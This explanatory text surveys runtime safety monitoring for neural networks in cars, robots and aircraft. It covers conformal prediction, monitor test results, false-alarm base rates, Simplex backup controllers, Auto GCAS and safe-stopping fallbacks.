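An ensemble gives a second measure of uncertainty. Engineers train several networks on the same task and look at both the average and the spread of their scores. An average of 0.5 for "pedestrian" can come from five networks that all give about 0.5, which suggests an ambiguous image, or from networks that split between 0.05 and 0.95, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Ensembles are weakest at detecting confident errors, where a monitor is most needed. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues showed that networks share their errors most when they are most certain, and when they agree on a wrong answer, the spread is small. Li and colleagues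 add that the spread measures doubt about which known label to choose, so it does not show when none of those labels fits.

With either measure, the network can abstain (give no answer) when its uncertainty is too high. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers given, but the network answers less often. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore requires guarantees on both the error rate and how often the network answers, since a network that always abstained would make no errors but would be useless.

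### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with any network, calibrated or not.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network did not see in training.
2. Give each example a calibration score that is high when the network did badly, such as one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
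3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores, and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q. It is the quantile.
4. For a new input, compute the same score for every possible label and keep each label whose score is at most q.

Suppose nine calibration images have the scores 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.21, 0.30, 0.42, 0.65 and 0.88, and the acceptable miss rate is 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth-lowest score, 0.65, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.35. If the network gives a new image 0.92 for "pedestrian", 0.05 for "cyclist" and 0.03 for "post", the set contains only "pedestrian". If it gives 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a car can brake in either case. If it gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the set is empty, which is a natural reason to abstain.

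The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine calibration images, its score for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. The correct label is in the set whenever its score takes one of the first eight places, which happens eight times in ten. In general,

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

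This requires the calibration data and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. It works with any network, but a poor one produces large sets.

Guaranteeing a low miss rate takes many calibration examples. With nine examples and a 5% miss rate, k is 10, but there is no tenth score, so the set has to include every label. The smallest usable n is 1/α − 1, which is 9,999 examples for a miss rate of one in 10,000. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robot failures with only five calibration runs on a real robot. That was too few to set a threshold for 10% false alarms, which takes nine runs by the same formula.

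The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 5% of frames come from night driving, a system can reach 90% coverage with 94.7% by day and 0% by night. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version whose guarantee holds separately for each action, so the cases in which a car decides to drive on would have their own guarantee. Coverage also does not determine how often the system can act. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) considers a system that acts when the set has one label and defers otherwise, and two such systems with the same coverage can defer at very different rates.

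Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, because roads, weather and tasks change. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms. They set one monitor's threshold on validation data to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but the rate on held-out tasks was 26.5%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* describes a monitor that keeps adjusting its threshold after deployment. In most simulated tests it kept false alarms at 8% to 9%, close to the 10% target, while a fixed threshold let them reach 23%. When several conditions changed at once, the adjusting monitor's rate still rose to between 19% and 37%. It also had to learn from successful runs only. When it adjusted after every run, it began to classify failures as normal, and the share of failures it caught fell from 94% to 29% in one set of tests.

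### Inputs, activations and outputs

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort monitors by what they watch.

Input monitors examine the data before the network processes it. One common type is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor flags any image with a large rebuilding error. Another type measures the smallest change to the input that would alter the network's output. That change tends to be much smaller for deliberate attacks than for genuine images.

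Activation monitors record the values of the network's internal units during training and look for departures from them. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, stored the patterns of units that training images activated and checked whether each new decision came from a similar pattern. A simpler method, box abstraction, stores the lowest and highest value of each unit and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that checking internal values is useful because an image can appear valid and produce a confident output even though the network has not activated the features it normally relies on.

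Output monitors use only the network's outputs. They may measure how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the labels, or check the outputs for consistency, for example whether an object vanishes between two frames. They need little computation and no access to the network's internals, but many of them miss errors that the network makes with high confidence.

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Their table of 16 methods also shows that much of this research is far from use on the road. Ten of the methods were tested at least partly on standard datasets of handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. Only one, which monitors the activations of a lidar-based detector, explicitly targets missed objects.

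### A test on runway detection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors on an aviation task in which a small object detector has to find the runway in images taken from an aircraft on its landing approach. The training collection held 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, and the researchers kept only the 7,868 that matched the stated operating conditions. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

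- The conditions monitor ignores the image. It checks the aircraft's distance, angles of approach, roll, pitch and yaw against fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway.
- The appearance monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
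- The activation monitor uses box abstraction on the last layer before the output. The researchers fitted it only to correct detections, a practice that Guérin and colleagues had found to raise the share of errors caught by a similar monitor from 75% to 77%.

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. Dario and colleagues report results as shares of all images. The table converts them into the share of errors each monitor caught, the share of correct images it rejected, and the error rate among the images it let through.

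| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Appearance | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activation | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Conditions + appearance | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| Conditions + activation | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| Appearance + activation | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

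Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The activation monitor caught about twice as many errors as would be expected by chance. The conditions and appearance monitors were barely better than chance, although the conditions monitor is meant to enforce the operating limits whether or not the detector is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because their gains nearly add up, but this is weak evidence because random rejections would also nearly add up.

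In a second test, the researchers altered the same images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The appearance monitor caught many more errors than in the first test, including every error under noise. But under the mildest noise, it also rejected nearly all of the 68% of images that the detector got right. It was also inconsistent, catching only 16% of the errors under medium frosted blur.

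The activation monitor did badly on altered images. Under the strongest noise, the detector erred on 82% of images, and the monitor caught 6% of those errors while rejecting 46% of the images the detector got right. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the activations behind each reported box, so it has nothing to check when the detector reports no runway. A monitor of this kind would have the same problem if a car's detector missed a pedestrian completely.

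Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. Their monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones may well exist, but rare errors are a problem even for a much better monitor.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network is wrong on one frame in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of the errors and gives a false alarm on 1% of the correct frames. In a million frames, the network makes 100 errors and gives 999,900 correct outputs.

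True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

At ten frames a second, the car has a false alarm every ten seconds and a true one about every 18 minutes, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about one in 100 frames to about one in 10,500.

A monitor's alarms are more likely to be true in tests that contain many failures than in use where failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluated a monitor for software agents on runs of which 87% were failures, and at least 97% of its alarms were true. If the same monitor were set to catch 63% of failures, with false alarms on 10% of good runs, only 25% of its alarms would be true when one run in 20 failed, and 6% when one in 100 did.

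A low false-alarm percentage can also mean frequent alarms. *Evidence of Absence* limited false alarms to 1%, 2% and 5% of short windows of hazard-free recording, which produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour. The recordings lasted only about six minutes, so the figure of 58 an hour is based on six alarms. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tried to predict when drivers would disengage their car's automation. One threshold gave false alarms in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows made up of them. A stricter threshold gave false alarms in 2.3% of the longer windows. It caught a third of the 308 disengagements and gave at least one second's notice for a fifth of all 308.

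*BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting handovers between driver and automation, counts false alarms per hour of driving, which is easier to interpret. At one false alarm an hour, the best models caught between 2% and 28% of handovers, depending on the type. The models in these two studies predict what drivers will do rather than when a network will err, but they also have to find rare events in long stretches of normal driving.

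### Living with false alarms

The usual remedy is to filter over time, for example by raising the alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row and clearing it only after a run of good ones. The gain is limited because false alarms, like missed detections, tend to persist from one frame to the next. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, *LSRE* (2025) used such a filter to reduce false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%, which is still about the 1% assumed in the example above. Filtering also delays true alarms. Waiting for two extra frames adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost three metres.

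Abstention can help more than filtering. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) used about six minutes of uneventful city driving to test a module that warns of conflicts with other road users. Letting the module abstain cut its false alarms from nine to two, or from 1.5 to 0.34 a minute, and filtering did not reduce them further. On motorway recordings unlike the data used to calibrate it, the improved module still gave 7.5 false alarms a minute.

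Another option is to choose a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. With about 105 false alarms for each true one, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if responding to a true alarm prevents more than 105 times the harm that a needless response causes. Easing off the accelerator may meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway probably would not.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this trade-off on two robot-control models that failed in 11% to 14% of their runs. When an alarm made the robot stop and start the task again, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would lose more time than it saved if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. For a real monitor, which raised the alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, the limit was at most 1.0%, but its false-alarm rate was about 7%. Having the arm pause,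 draw back and try again instead cut the net time lost by acting on alarms by a factor of between 3 and 13, but still no monitor clearly did better than ignoring failures until the time ran out. One monitor did save time overall on a weakened model that failed in 34% of its runs, where false alarms were a smaller part of the total. These results measure time rather than injuries, and many more false alarms should be acceptable in a system whose missed errors can kill.

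Designers can also tune a monitor to flag only the errors that matter, for example by excluding missed pedestrians who are far from the car's path. This removes alarms about harmless errors, but it also makes the target errors rarer. If one error in a hundred is hazardous, only one frame in a million in the example contains an error the monitor should flag. Tuning then increases the share of alarms that are true only if it cuts the false-alarm rate by more than a hundredfold, perhaps because the monitor can exclude most of the scene.

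### Failure probabilities and recovery deadlines

An alarm is easier to use if the system also knows how likely the network is to fail in the present conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate this by dividing the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy, night", and keeping a separate count of successes and failures for each. If a detector has found r people and missed s in some situation, the estimated probability that it finds the next one is

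(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting belief, which has less influence as data accumulate. The method also tracks uncertainty, which shrinks as the count grows. When the system cannot determine which situation it is in, it divides each new observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities.

Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector tested on 24,650 people in images from American roads. The detector found 65% of them, both overall and in clear daylight. Its estimated detection rate was 58% on rainy nights and 25% in fog at dawn or dusk, where it found 5 people and missed 17. With so few cases, the true rate in that fog could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, but even 44% is well below the overall rate. For a truck on a foggy night there was one example, which the detector missed, and the formula gives 33% instead of zero.

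These probabilities apply to a situation, so they cannot show which frame is wrong. They can show where errors are common enough to make alarms credible. If a detector misses most people in fog, an alarm in fog is much more likely to be correct. The estimates depend on correct labels for weather and light, and when the researchers moved clear-day results into the fog category, the fog estimate rose misleadingly. The method also gives every miss the same weight, although Herd and colleagues note that missing a nearby pedestrian is far more dangerous than missing a distant, half-hidden one. Each new condition multiplies the number of situations, leaving many with hardly any data.

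An alarm must also come early enough for the robot to recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this deadline in simulation by saving the robot's state throughout each run, then restarting many times from each saved point and either continuing or making the short recovery manoeuvre. They set the deadline at the last saved point where the robot still had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. For one control model, 14 of 66 failed runs had such a point if the robot could only continue, and 34 did if it could also use the manoeuvre. With both options, the median deadline in those 34 runs was step 64 of 220. The monitor for lack of progress detected 88% of this model's failures, but its alarms came on average at step 133.

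## Switching to a simple verified backup

In the tests on robot arms, the monitor's alarm came, on average, well after the typical deadline for recovery. A Simplex design builds that deadline into its switching rule, which depends on whether a simple backup could still bring the machine to safety. The rule therefore doesn't require checking whether the network's output is correct.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace the design to a 2001 article by their co-author Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. An untrusted controller, which can be a neural network or anything else too complex to verify, runs the machine in normal operation. A trusted backup does much less, perhaps only braking, and is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Switching logic, which must also be trustworthy, chooses between the two at every control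 step.

Simplex belongs to a family of designs called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes these designs as filters between the controller and the machine. The filter takes in the machine's state and the untrusted controller's proposed command, and passes on a command that is verifiably safe. Simplex does this by switching to the verified backup controller, while other designs in the family change the proposed command as little as possible.

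The filter works the same way with any controller, so engineers don't need to verify it again when they change the controller. After a network is retrained, its failure-free miles must be counted again from zero, but the safety case for a verified backup still holds. Hobbs and colleagues add that even with runtime assurance, engineers still need some confidence in the untrusted controller.

### States from which the backup can recover

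Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are safe from states that merely break no safety rule. From a safe state, the system can go on obeying the rules for all future time. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour breaks no rule, because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not in a safe state, because no brakes can prevent the crash.

Let C be the set of states that break no rule. A subset R of C is recoverable if the backup, once in charge, never lets the machine leave it:

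x(t₀) ∈ R ⟹ x(t) ∈ R for all t ≥ t₀

Here x(t) is the state at time t, which for a car might be its speed and its distance from the obstacle. R depends on the backup as well as on the machine. A backup that can steer around an obstacle has a larger recoverable set than one that can only brake, so the network can keep control for longer.

For simple machines, engineers can write a formula for the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. For others, the computer can simulate the backup from the current state at every control step and check that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

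Braking in a straight line needs only a formula. Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, the brakes take a time τ to respond, and the car then slows at a constant rate a. It needs a distance

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 m/s²,

d = 20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 m

The switch must therefore happen at least 37.3 metres before the obstacle. With ten checks a second, the car covers two metres between checks, so the logic has to switch at the first check within 39.3 metres of the obstacle, because the next one might come too late.

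### The safety argument and its premises

We can show that this car never hits the obstacle by reasoning one control step at a time. The car starts in a recoverable state. At each step, the switching logic calculates the state that the network's command would put the car in. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over, which by definition keeps the car in a recoverable state. Either way, the car is in a recoverable state at the next step, where the same reasoning applies.

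The network's quality appears nowhere in this argument, so the conclusion holds for a badly trained network as much as for a good one. It does rest on four premises about everything else:

- The state estimate is right, including the position of the obstacle.
- The model of the car's motion is right.
- The backup works when called.
- The switch happens in time.

For the braking example, the table gives the car's speed when it hits the obstacle if one premise is false and the logic switches to the backup at what it calculates to be the last safe moment. These speeds do not account for the time between checks.

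| What is wrong | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Distance reading 5% too high | 17 km/h |
| Speed reading 5% too low | 23 km/h |
| Delay of 0.5 s instead of 0.2 s | 31 km/h |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 42 km/h |
| Obstacle missing from the state estimate | 72 km/h |

A small error in the measured distance reduces the safety margin by less than two metres. An error in speed reduces it more because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the network misses an obstacle, the switching logic calculates that the road is clear and never switches to the backup. A backup that relies on the same network for its list of obstacles therefore offers no protection against that network's most dangerous mistake.

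The standard remedy for errors in the model of motion is to plan for the worst case. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from its model, and recommend models that explicitly include the uncertainty. If the road may be wet and both readings may be off by 5%, the car in the example has to switch at about 62 metres instead of 37. The guarantee then covers these conditions, but the car also brakes for many obstacles it could have passed or approached safely.

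The backup depends on physical parts such as brake lines and actuators. Simplex designs normally assume that these parts work and leave them to conventional engineering. The backup also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A car can stop, though stopping in traffic has its own dangers, while an aeroplane in flight needs a manoeuvre it can sustain.

A more basic timing failure occurs when the machine leaves the recoverable set before the switching logic has anything to react to. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car in the example cannot stop in time from any speed above about 44 km/h. Only a rule that slows the car near parked vans, before any pedestrian appears, would have kept it recoverable, and engineers have to think of that rule when they define the set.

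If the premises hold almost always, the design makes testing much easier. Suppose the backup has to take over from a network once in 1,000 hours and fails in one takeover out of 10,000. The system then fails once in ten million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a failure. Engineers could instead support the claim about the backup with 30,000 successful takeovers, which they can trigger deliberately. They would then need only a few thousand hours of driving to estimate how often the backup has to take over. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the backup works as well when the network actually fails as it does in the triggered takeovers. Heavy rain, for example, could cause network errors and lengthen the braking distance at the same time.

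### The record of Auto GCAS

The backup of this kind with the longest field record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account, describes how it works. The system uses precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and a stored digital map of the terrain to predict whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

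In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third shout, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, a switch three or four seconds later would have been too late to prevent a crash.

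By the latest count, automatic ground collision avoidance has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, gave this figure when announcing that Israel's F-16s would also get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's page gives the same total. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which co-developed the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

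Counting a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves of another fighter, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one, following a separate analysis within the Defense Department. In one of the disputed cases, from 2016, the software only sounded an alert and the disoriented pilot pulled up unaided. The alert may well have saved the pilot's life, but the case is evidence for warning pilots rather than for switching control to a backup.

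A list of saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and the crashes that happened despite the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which make up three quarters of all F-16 deaths. Comparing crash rates between F-16s with and without the system would test that figure better than counting saves. Still, a dozen cases with recorded flight data are strong evidence that the switch works in real emergencies.

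It is less clear how far this supports a backup for a neural network. The untrusted controller in Auto GCAS is a human pilot, but Hobbs and colleagues correctly treat that as a detail, because the safety argument makes no assumption about who or what is flying. The analogy is weaker for the state estimate, since the aircraft carries a map of ground that does not move, while a car has to use sensors to find obstacles, including pedestrians, as it drives. Pilots also rarely need rescuing, whereas a poor network could need its backup every few minutes, which would give the backup many more chances to fail.

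### Learned controllers on aircraft

An aircraft taxiing along a runway is an easier case than a car in traffic, because the main danger is leaving the tarmac. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a demonstration by the avionics firm Collins Aerospace in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft, using camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline. The design follows ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify.

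Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One adds up GPS velocity readings, another finds the painted centreline with ordinary edge detection, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues one of three commands (normal, slow or halt) based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. The team generated both the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs meet them.

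To test the design, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks, one trained only on morning images and run at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft within its safety limits. Cofer reports individual runs and gives no failure rate, so the demonstration shows that the design can contain a badly trained network, but not how reliably. The proof covers the switching programs but not the sensors. The monitors are also less independent than they look, because the inertial estimate starts from a GPS or camera position and the camera estimate resets the GPS one. A bad position fix can therefore pass from one monitor to another.

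Cofer questions more generally whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. The network may also seem unnecessary if GPS can find the centreline. The usual answer is that the monitor has an easier job. A controller needs a precise position at every moment to steer smoothly along a line, but a monitor needs only a rough one to tell whether the aircraft is about to leave a wide runway. This answer works for taxiing but less well for recognising a pedestrian, where the safety question is almost as hard as the original task.

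The standard is still changing. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, discusses the thinking behind the standard's second revision. The co-authors include staff of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Learned controllers have also flown a full-size fighter, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Defense News reports that AI agents flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with two weeks of mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

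Earlier agents in the same programme had beaten human pilots five times out of five in simulation, but they had not been trained on the safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The flights show that learned agents can follow such rules in demanding conditions, but they are weak evidence about how often the agents fail. Even if a takeover were needed on about one flight in seven, 21 flights could still pass without one. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights, so they did not all test the same system.

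The dogfights also provide little evidence about the backup, because nobody used it. At 1,200 miles an hour an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a person has very little time to notice a mistake and take over.

### Backups with their own obstacle detector

To guard a car against missed obstacles, the backup needs its own way of detecting them. Bansal and several of the same colleagues published such a design, Perception Simplex, in 2024. A learned system drives the car. Beside it runs a safety layer whose obstacle detector contains no learned parts. The detector groups lidar echoes by their geometry, and its designers derived conditions under which it is certain to find an obstacle. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be found if its height y satisfies

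y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. The taller an obstacle is, the further away detection is guaranteed.

This bound limits how fast the car can drive. If the safety layer is guaranteed to detect the lowest obstacle that matters up to 30 metres away, the car must be able to stop within 30 metres, which means driving no faster than about 64 km/h with the brakes in the earlier example. When the safety layer finds a critical obstacle that the learned system has missed, it brings the car to a full stop. It only has to detect that something is there, not identify it, so its task is much easier to verify than a pedestrian detector's.

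*Synergistic Simplex* tested this design and a new version of it in the CARLA driving simulator. To inject missed detections, the researchers recorded what the learned driver did on an empty road and replayed those actions with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's own lane and ten with it close by in a neighbouring lane.

| Design | Own lane: collisions | Own lane: routes finished | Neighbouring lane: collisions | Neighbouring lane: routes finished |
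|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the obstacle in its lane, the unguarded car crashed every time and the guarded cars never did. The guarded cars also never finished the route, partly because the researchers ended each run once emergency braking had stopped the car. Ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about one in four, so the main evidence for the design is the proof. The runs serve as a check that the software behaves as the proof predicts.

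The proof assumes that all obstacles stand still, all sensors work, and the brakes respond. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which covers much motorway driving, but they leave crossing and oncoming traffic as an open problem. They ran the simulations in clear daylight with no other traffic. The lidar took only two readings a second, so a car at 20 m/s would travel ten metres between readings. This would raise the switching distance in the earlier example from 37 metres to 47.

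#### Which learned outputs the backup may use

The results for the obstacle in the neighbouring lane show the main weakness of Perception Simplex. The safety layer had no information about lanes, so it treated nearly everything in view as if it lay in the car's path, including this obstacle, which was no threat. In the new version, the safety layer uses lane markings from the learned system. It brakes fully for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

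Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from depending on learned outputs, because a fault in the learned part could then disable the layer that guards against it. Bansal and colleagues derive an exception by diagramming the software with arrows from each component to those that depend on it. They then sort the learned outputs by their position relative to the obstacle detector, the learned component that the safety layer guards.

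The safety layer must not use an output upstream of the learned detector, such as a cleaned-up camera image that feeds it. If the cleaning step erased a pedestrian, both the detector and the safety layer could miss her. The safety layer also must not use downstream outputs, such as the planned path, because they would create a loop that the analysis cannot handle. It can use an output on a separate branch, such as lane detection. Lanes and obstacles are not calculated from each other, so a missed obstacle cannot corrupt the lane markings that the safety layer relies on.

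This leaves the case in which both are wrong together. Suppose the lane detector places the boundary too far to one side, and a pedestrian in the car's own lane appears to be in the next one. If the learned driver has also missed her, Perception Simplex would brake and the new version would only ease off the accelerator. Write f₁ for the chance that a lane error alone causes a dangerous action, f₂ for the chance that an unguarded missed obstacle does, and f₃ for the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the chance of a dangerous action is

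Learned driver alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

Perception Simplex: f₁

Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the three results are 91%, 10% and about 50%.

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk. They argue that a car with wrong lane markings is already unsafe, like one with broken brakes, and that neither design was ever guaranteed to cover that case. The comparison favors the lane detector, because a lane error that lasts half a second often does no harm by itself and becomes deadly mainly when combined with a missed pedestrian. "Independent" in their proof means only that neither output feeds the other. In their test car, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, and the experiments on redundancy found that networks looking at the same images tend to fail together. Accepting the extra risk is safest where a conventional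 method, such as a stored map, can check the lane markings.

### Unnecessary and repeated switching

A backup that switches too readily can make a machine useless. A car that follows another at 20 m/s with a two-second gap is 40 metres behind it. If the backup assumes the car ahead could stop instantly, and allows for wet roads and sensor errors, it requires a gap of 62 metres and will brake constantly. Operators may then turn the backup off.

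Knowing the state more precisely can reduce overcaution by allowing a smaller margin. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because its terrain map and navigation are good. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force also formally required that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

Adding milder responses can also reduce unnecessary stops. In the taxiing demonstration, a command to slow down had this effect on the runway. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, so the aircraft stays recoverable for longer while the network and the monitors improve their estimates. Releasing the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane has a similar effect, but it makes the trip slower. The cars that finished the simulated route under Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

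In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer can also send the position of a missed obstacle back to the learned driver's planner and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the backup brakes. The driver used in CARLA could not accept this information, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car finished 29 of 39 runs that had an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one car.

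Repeated switching between the network and the backup can also cause problems. Suppose the brakes in the example slow the car at 8 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² the model assumed. After about half a second of braking, the car has slowed to 16 m/s and is back in a recoverable state, so the logic returns control to the network. The network still has not detected the obstacle and accelerates, and the logic switches to the backup again almost at once. As this repeats, the car moves towards the obstacle in a series of jerks. This is consistent with the safety argument because every switch happens in time, but the argument's model may leave out the effects of rapid switching on tyres, actuators or the driver behind.

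The simplest way to prevent repeated switching is to leave a gap between the two thresholds, so that the backup takes over at 37 metres but returns control only when the car has far more room than it needs. Perception Simplex goes further and keeps braking until the car has stopped, which prevents repeated switching during the stop but interrupts more journeys.

In Cofer's design, the aircraft can resume normal taxiing under the network's control after a temporary slowdown or halt only if a confidence monitor finds that the camera images resemble the training data. Monitors of this kind miss many errors, but a miss does relatively little harm here because the position monitors keep running. They can stop the aircraft again if the network takes over too early and steers towards the edge.

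## Safe stopping and remote help as fallbacks

When an automated road vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach what the standard SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because the risk need not be the lowest available. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Safety is also outside the standard's stated scope.

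In J3016, a Level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a Level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, because otherwise a car that halts in the middle of a junction could meet it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

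Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can safely shut down when something goes wrong. A welding robot behind a fence, for example, is harmless once it loses power. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, as an aircraft in flight must. A car parked at the kerb can be fail-safe, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway has to be fail-operational, because it must keep steering and monitoring the traffic until it reaches the shoulder.

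The safest places to stop are the hardest to reach. Braking to a halt in the lane requires little more than working brakes, but it leaves the car where others may hit it. Pulling over requires steering, a map and a correct picture of the surroundings, any of which the car may have just lost. A stop that is harmless on an empty side street can also be dangerous on a bridge, in front of an ambulance, or when a hundred other cars stop at the same moment.

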